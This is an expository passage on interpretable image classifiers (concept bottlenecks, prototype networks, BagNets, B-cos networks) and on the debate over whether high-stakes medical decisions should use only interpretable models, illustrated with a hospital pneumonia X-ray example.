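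Part of the problem comes from how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", even if its wings are not visible. The cleaned labels match the records for individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. Because all crows share the same labels, a network that recognises the species can predict every concept correctly without using the wings in the image. Rounding the concept scores does not prevent this, because the pattern of rounded scores can still identify the species.

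Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on, trained the networks on concepts only, and tested how well the species could be recovered from the scores. Species accuracy was 72 percent with a normal ResNet-50, 43 percent with patches of 33×33 pixels, and 16 percent with 9×9 pixels. Most of the extra information therefore came from outside the immediate area, although very small patches also made the concepts harder to predict. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

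The concept embedding model gave the worst explanations. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept described, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, which the concept scores would hardly have shown.

### The defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A strict bottleneck predicts only from the concepts on its list, so it can't classify reptiles reliably if the list omits scales.

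The main evidence comes from the bird data with only 22 concepts. A strict model, trained independently, named 47.6 percent of the species correctly. A hybrid model, which had the 22 concepts plus 500 neurons with no assigned meaning, reached 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the additional information covers what the concepts lack and the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

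Hybrid models do not behave this way by default. Some hardly respond to corrections, because f can ignore the named concepts and rely on its other inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value, which rewards f for using the concepts. The resulting hybrid and the strict model shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. A hybrid without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model, while two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45.

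This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a weaker defence of the explanation the user sees. The gain of nearly 26 points came from neurons without names, and in the hospital's network those neurons could encode the mark of a portable X-ray machine. Espinosa Zarlenga rightly regards shortcuts as a problem of deep networks in general, but a hospital might have chosen a bottleneck to keep shortcuts out. A strict model with poor accuracy would at least show that the list of findings needs to be longer.

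### When a correct correction does harm

Even a bottleneck without any leakage can respond badly to an honest correction. Take the hospital's first formula and a heart failure patient with clouded lungs and an enlarged heart, both of which g misses:

| Doctor's corrections | Clouding | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Clouding only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
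| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

The two mistakes had cancelled out. A doctor who fixes one and then has to see another patient leaves the system worse than before.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that such partial corrections can do any amount of harm even when the two conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. The conditions concern what information the model stores and where, but not how f responds to values that did not occur together in training.

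They then trained hybrid models on the bird data with 50 concepts and corrected them in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But 91.2 percent of the orders passed through a stage at which the average loss was higher than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues added a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

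penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent and left accuracy at about 78 percent. The harm was usually slight, and the average worst rise in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Even with a low average, a correction can do real damage for a few patients, and the doctor on duty is much more likely to check two findings than fifty.

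### Concepts added to a trained network

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many designers now add a bottleneck to a pretrained network. They may use a language model to generate the concepts and a model trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, to identify which ones fit each picture. Other designers start from features the network has already learned. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracts features from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, gives each the name whose CLIP representation lies closest to it, and builds a classifier on the named features. This avoids imposing concepts that the network never learned, but the names are guesses that somebody has to check.

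A network built on borrowed concepts can classify images accurately even when those concepts are irrelevant to the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs", and in another test with terms from Roman law. Models of a common type still correctly classified more than 85 percent of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

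This happens because both steps in these models are weighted sums. Suppose the trained network supplies two features, a and b, and the best score for some class is 3a + b. Let the two "concepts" be c₁ = a + b and c₂ = a − b, whatever they are named. Then 2c₁ + c₂ = 3a + b, so the classifier produces exactly the same score as it would without a bottleneck.

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the first step, which prevents the two steps from collapsing into one sum. Irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the same photographs. This is a clear improvement, but a model with meaningless concepts still scores far above the 1 percent expected from guessing. With sensible concepts and additional training to imitate an ordinary classifier, their model reached 85.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.3 percent for the ordinary classifier.

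Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that random concepts did nearly as well as meaningful ones on photographs. They then tested models on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. Models whose concept labels came from an automatic object detector classified every shape correctly. But when they replaced the learned f with the correct rule for combining the concepts, accuracy fell to 4 percent, hardly better than guessing among 36 classes. The learned f had been compensating for concept scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

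After the researchers flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the concepts were still 98 percent correct. Random errors average out in training, but consistent ones do not, such as when a labelling model reports a boat wherever there is water. The object detector was trained on natural photographs, so it may do better on those than on drawn shapes. But a company that used a general model to label findings on X-rays would face the same kind of mismatch.

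### This looks like that

Some visual evidence is hard to name, and a prototype network can point to an example instead. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). A CNN turns the image into a grid, typically 7×7, with a list of numbers for each cell. Each class has its own prototypes, ten per species in the bird experiments, and each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The network measures the distance d between a prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity:

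similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant, such as 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. For a close match with d² = 0.1, the similarity is log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40. For a poor match with d² = 4, it is log(5/4.0001) = 0.22. A perfect match would score 9.21. The network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid for each prototype, so it records how strongly the prototype appears somewhere in the image.

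During training, gradient descent moves the prototypes freely, so they don't correspond to anything a person could look at. The method therefore periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its class. This step, called projection, lets the network display a prototype as a patch of an actual photograph.

The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. If pneumonia had two prototypes with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, and their similarities were 2.40 and 0.22, they would contribute 2.64 + 0.20 = 2.84. The hospital could show the patient the part of their X-ray that matched best, beside the training patch it matched. The company could also record whose X-ray each prototype came from, which would link an answer to particular training images. The link would be incomplete, because every other training image also affected the CNN that measures the distances.

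### Alike for the network, not for people

The sum at the end of ProtoPNet is easy to follow, but the distance d comes from a deep CNN. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues argued in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that two patches can be close by the network's measure without looking alike to a person. They altered images by amounts that people barely notice and made prototypes match unrelated parts of a bird. The faint traces left by ordinary JPEG compression could also change the similarities. Adversarial examples can therefore corrupt the explanation as well as the answer. The HIVE user studies also found that people's judgements of similarity often differed from the network's.

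The highlighted patch may also be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet finds the best-matching cell in the 7×7 grid and highlights the corresponding area of the image, but after dozens of layers, a cell's values can depend on most of the image. Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues showed in a 2023 benchmark that changes outside the highlighted area can alter the similarity score. A box around clouded lung tissue might therefore score highly partly because of a mark in the corner of the X-ray.

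Saralajew and colleagues removed this uncertainty in their audit. Each of their concept scores is the best match between a learned list of numbers and a single 33×33 patch, so the location is exact. Even so, the concepts often peaked in the wrong place. After training on the cleaned species labels, concepts located on the head peaked near the head in 80 percent of cases, but those located on the body peaked in the right area in only 18 percent. The head is the best clue to the species, and nothing in the labels required the network to use other areas. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59 and 46 percent. Knowing exactly which patch produced a score therefore doesn't establish that the patch is evidence for what the concept's label names.

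### Repairs and editing

Another common fault is that prototypes repeat one another. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows a bird for which three of the four strongest prototypes point to nearly the same spot by the wing. The paper's method discards the background, sorts the remaining patches of each class into groups of roughly equal size, and uses the average of each group as a prototype. The equal sizes prevent one body part from accounting for every prototype. The paper checks the result by measuring how much the highlighted boxes overlap and how much of the object they cover.

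The patches come from a DINO vision transformer, so the repair does not carry over directly to a CNN. A display also has to show the real patch nearest to each average, because the average itself is not a patch of any real image.

When a user spots a bad prototype, retraining the network with new instructions to remove it can take days and may not work. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for users to edit the model without retraining. A Rashomon set is a collection of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

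Their tool, Proto-RSet, keeps the CNN and the prototypes as they are and varies only the final weights w. Near the best weights w*, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, so all weights with a loss below some limit θ lie roughly in the region

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*),

where H is the table of second derivatives that influence functions also use. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in many dimensions. To delete a prototype, the tool looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are some, it picks new values for the other weights from among them. If there are none, it reports that the model cannot do without the prototype at the required accuracy. In one case, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another one that looked fairly different.

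Donnelly and colleagues computed these regions in under 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of CNN and data set, and the edits took seconds. The models stayed accurate on new images as the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes. Users could also remove biases that the researchers had planted in a bird model.

An engineer at the hospital could use such a tool to delete a prototype that shows the mark of a portable X-ray machine. But deleting the prototype does not change the CNN. If the mark also raises the similarity score for a prototype that shows lung tissue, the mark will still influence the prediction, and the screen will no longer show any sign of it. The engineer would still need to test for that influence by painting out the mark.

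### Adding up evidence from small patches

A CNN can also be built so that an exact heatmap comes with every answer. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge did this in 2019 with BagNets. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not look at neighbouring positions. Each cell of the last layer then depends on a small square of the image, and on nothing outside it. The network computes the evidence for each class from every square separately and averages it:

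score for a class = average over all squares of the evidence in that square.

If an X-ray had only four squares, with evidence for pneumonia of 4, 1, −2 and 1, the score would be their average, 1. A heatmap of those four numbers would account for the whole score, and making it would not require choosing a baseline or averaging gradients.

A BagNet using patches of 33×33 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the full ResNet-50. With 17×17-pixel patches, the accuracy was about the same as AlexNet's. The network mentioned earlier that was limited to 9×9-pixel patches was also a BagNet.

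Like other heatmaps, this one does not show what in a square mattered. Some diagnoses also need more than local evidence. For example, doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. On a 224×224 X-ray, a 33-pixel square covers about a seventh of the width, so no square contains both edges of the heart, and averaging discards the distance between them. A BagNet might therefore detect clouding quite well but still have trouble distinguishing pneumonia from heart failure.

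### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, introduced by Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele in 2022, have no such limit on distance. They replace the ordinary weighted sum w · x in every neuron with

output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1),

where w has length 1, cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights, and B is a constant such as 2. Take w = (1, 0) and B = 2. The input (5, 0) points exactly the same way, so the output is the full 5. The input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 but a cosine of only 0.6, so the output is 1.8. A neuron can reach a high output only if its weights line up with its input, and training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

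For any one image, the whole network is then equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, W(x) · x, with weights that depend on the image. An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a weighted sum, but its biases must be added to get the score, and the weights usually look like noise. B-cos networks have no biases, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score. Their weights also tend to form recognisable pictures of the object. Böhle and colleagues give the network each colour and its inverse, so that dark pixels, such as those of air-filled lungs, can contribute too.

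In a 2023 extension of this work, a B-cos version of ResNet-50 classified about 76 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess, almost the same share as an ordinary ResNet-50 with basic training.

The sum is exact only for the given image, because a different image gets different weights. In the example with the input (3, 4), the second number contributes 0 to the output of 1.8, but changing it from 4 to 0 would align the input with the weights and raise the output to 3. If such a heatmap showed no contribution from the heart, a doctor could not conclude that a smaller heart would have left the score unchanged.

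## Whether high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models

If designers can build networks that show some of their own reasons, a hospital may wonder whether it should still buy one that shows none. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that it usually should not. Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to design ProtoPNet, argues roughly as follows:

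1. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be wholly faithful to it.
2. For most high-stakes decisions, someone could build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
3. When the stakes are high, misunderstanding a model can do serious harm.
4. So people should use interpretable models for these decisions, instead of black boxes with explanations.

Rudin accepts that some decisions may need a black-box model, but had not come across such a decision in years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

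### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and users may not know which those are. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions but misrepresent how the model makes them. For example, software might use only age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in Rudin's data, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, although the software never uses race.

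This is right about explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, which is how Rudin defines "explanation". But an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, a test that paints out the mark a portable X-ray machine leaves on an image can correctly show that the mark raised a patient's score.

In their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues argue that even inaccurate explanations can be useful. Doctors often explain their judgments in ways that do not match how they reached them, yet their colleagues rely on these explanations. The paper also cites the experiment in which radiologists did better with the AI and heatmaps than with the AI alone, and a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs.

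Hatherley and colleagues add that a good justification for a decision need not be the real reason for it. A manager might cite a lack of money when rejecting a plan, while secretly worrying about their own position. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject the plan, but they admit that the manager would not change the decision if money turned up. Similarly, a heatmap over clouded lungs might help a doctor justify giving antibiotics, but if the network was really responding to something else, the heatmap would be a poor guide to what the network will do with the next patient.

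The defence is also weaker for images than for tables of data. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor who learns that a prediction rested on blood sugar can judge whether that makes sense. A highlighted kidney is less informative, because the doctor cannot tell whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

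Still, Rudin concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed that the network of Zech and colleagues had picked up on the word "portable" in X-rays. If so, imperfect explanations can catch some of the errors that matter most.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

The support for the claim about accuracy comes largely from tables. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare methods on credit records from the American scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan:

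| Model | Accuracy (percent) | AUROC (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum) | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Two-layer additive model, designed to be readable | 73.8 | 80.6 |

The differences are no larger than the variation between test runs. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72 percent. These models perform similarly even though they rely on different facts about the borrower. FICO had supplied the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well as a black box.

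Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the idea that also underlies the editing tool Proto-RSet. If f* is the best model and θ is a small tolerance, the set contains every model f with

loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + θ.

Suppose a model predicts infection whenever a patient's temperature is above some threshold, and call a threshold simple if it is a whole number of degrees. Every threshold is within half a degree of a simple one. If all thresholds from 37.4 to 38.6 degrees work about equally well, they must include a simple one, 38, but if only those from 37.81 to 37.86 work, none of them is simple.

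Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr make the general argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for ten non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least ten simple models. But they also acknowledge that it is generally hard to prove that a particular set contains an interpretable model.

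Rudin and colleagues think that noise is one reason Rashomon sets are often large. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, in which case no model can predict both correctly. When data are noisy, a complicated model tends to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to switch to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of the simpler models perform about equally well.

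### From tables to images

The argument therefore requires that many good models exist and that simple models closely resemble the complex ones. Both conditions may fail for images. In a later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) treats recognising objects as a problem without noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that large Rashomon sets may be less common for such problems, and that very complex networks dominate computer vision.

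Diagnosing pneumonia is noisier than recognising chairs, because pneumonia and heart failure can cloud the lungs in much the same way. There may well be many equally good networks for the hospital's task, but that would not make any of them simple. A temperature threshold can always be rounded to a nearby whole number, but no short rule about a few pixels comes close to what a CNN computes. Rudin agrees that a model using only a few pixels makes no sense.

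For images, "interpretable" therefore has to mean something weaker, such as a prototype network, which compares parts of an image with stored examples. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a review of challenges for the field, Rudin and others note that some networks with such constraints were as accurate as ordinary ones, and conclude that vision also has Rashomon sets. This is reasonable evidence that a network can have readable steps without losing accuracy. A person can follow every step of the seven-endpoint tree, so it needs no separate explanation. But a prototype network still measures similarity with a deep CNN that nobody fully understands, so Rudin's objection to black boxes still partly applies to it.

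### What recent comparisons show

The case for interpretable models is fairly strong for tabular data, but it has weakened. Generalised additive models add up a separate curve for each input, so predicted risk can, for example, rise with age and then level off. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small data sets, but lose accuracy when the answer depends mainly on combinations of inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. The network beat standard interpretable models on nearly every data set tested and roughly matched black boxes on several, but was slightly behind the best tree-based methods on one data set.

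*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of interpretable models, tested 16 methods on 216 tabular datasets. It mainly compared these methods with one another, so it does not settle whether high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models. No method was reliably best for yes-or-no predictions, so a company that tries only one interpretable model may miss a better one. Methods that search for a short formula or a small tree took much longer to train.

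Rudin's argument relies on the observation that complicated methods tend to perform alike on tabular data. This was still roughly true of the leading methods in *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking. On average, the best method on each data set had an error 7.6 percent lower than that of a tuned ensemble of CatBoost models, a popular kind of boosted trees. By November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) put this gap at 20.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for Kumo-Tabular, one of a new generation of models pretrained on many tables.

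These figures are relative, so a 20 percent reduction lowers an error rate of 10 percent to 8 percent. With 99 methods in the ranking, some will also come first on a data set by luck. The figures compare black boxes only with each other, so they do not measure how far behind an interpretable model would be. But they do show that a more complex method can still outperform others on tabular data, which Rudin, in her 2025 essay, considers impossible for many noisy problems.

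On images, whether an interpretable model is as accurate as an ordinary network depends on the task and on how strict the design is. The two-stage eye-scan system made as many errors as a single network, and concept bottlenecks matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but not on birds. Designs that prevent information from leaking past the concepts have often lost accuracy. These results are not enough to predict how accurate an interpretable version of the hospital's network would be.

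### A fair comparison

To find out, the company would have to train both kinds of model with the same X-rays, image size, pretraining and tuning effort, and use the same patients in the final test. A concept bottleneck learns from radiologists' findings as well as diagnoses, so the ordinary network should also be trained to predict those findings.

Published comparisons often fall short of this. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, leave out data sets where it does badly, and sometimes compare a tree-building method from 1984 with a modern neural network. In one table, *XNNTab* has to compare its own average over five splits of the data with other papers' results from a single split.

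A small gap in accuracy is also weak evidence that one model is better. If one model classifies 910 of 1,000 patients correctly and the other 900, chance could easily account for the difference. The test should include patients from other hospitals, since a shortcut can make a model look better than it is.

Rudin also objects to tests on a fixed data set, drawing on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The records included typed repair notes and nineteenth-century cable accounts. On the fixed data, the methods differed by at most 1 percent. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions more than any change of method had. To allow for this, a fair comparison could give each team the same time to improve its training data, while keeping the test patients hidden.

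### High stakes and untested theories

Rudin's main example of the harm complexity can do is COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. It needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. A machine-learning method produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is a strong case for replacing COMPAS, but it doesn't apply to X-rays, because their pixels aren't typed in by hand and no list of three rules could interpret them.

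The philosopher Alex John London draws the opposite conclusion from high stakes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium helps stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that what matters most to patients is whether something works, and that careful tests can show this without a theory of how it works. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

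Theories can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed it did not. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for their lower accuracy. London also argues that the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma shows that people should use a model only for the task on which they have tested it, not that models need to be interpretable.

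Critics reply that an AI system differs from a drug. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a drug's measured effect is often said to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. This is a good reason to retest a model at each hospital, but it does not show that interpretability could replace testing. Cinà and colleagues say that nobody has to choose between interpretability and testing, since developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before they spend money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues also note that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, so medicine does demand some understanding of complex tools.

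Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that the most accurate model may not be best for patients, because doctors may ignore advice they do not understand. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 percent of the time, a black box 92 percent and an interpretable model 90 percent. If doctors follow the black box in half the cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they are right in 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 80 = 86 percent of cases. If they follow the interpretable model in nine cases out of ten, they are right in 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 percent.

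The arithmetic is correct, but experiments would have to show whether doctors behave this way. London, who also wants trials that measure patients' health and not just a model's accuracy, could accept this point.

### Do users understand interpretable models?

The last example assumes that doctors follow an interpretable model because they understand it, but they may follow it just because it is labeled interpretable. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that clinicians may place too much confidence in models advertised as explainable, and seem less able to notice and correct major errors when using them. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights made people worse at spotting a bad prediction.

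Rudin and colleagues reply in part that "understandable models have understandable flaws". They expect users to find faults in the first interpretable model they see, and want to give them tools for choosing a better one from the Rashomon set. The manhole project supports this for experts who have time to study a model, but it is much weaker evidence for a doctor who has two minutes at night.

### What each side would ask of the hospital

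Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, the hospital would ask the company to make a serious attempt at a readable design, such as a concept bottleneck, and compare it fairly with the present network. In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues also allow exceptions where no practical interpretable model exists, where nobody needs a reason, or where a model is 100 percent accurate. Their example of the last is finding lesions in medical images, which is hard to accept because real systems for this task make mistakes.

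London would have the hospital test the network on the kinds of patients the hospital treats, including those with heart failure, and compare the results with normal care in a trial that measures patients' health. The hospital could then use the network only for the tested task and would have to keep checking the network's accuracy.

In their 2026 defence, Hatherley and colleagues would add heatmaps but not rely on them. The hospital would train its staff, introduce the system in a way it could reverse, and watch for errors afterwards. It would tell doctors how the company designed and tested the network and where the network tends to fail. It might also require them to record their own diagnosis before seeing the score.

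A careful hospital could meet all of these demands. They conflict only if the black box turns out to be more accurate. Suppose it mistakes heart failure for pneumonia in 30 of 500 patients, and a concept bottleneck does so in 45. Rudin's stricter rule would not forbid the black box, because the concept bottleneck is not as accurate, and London would favour the black box if the trial went well. The 2023 paper by Hatherley and colleagues gives a reason to find out first how many of those 45 mistakes doctors would catch by noticing that the system had missed an enlarged heart.
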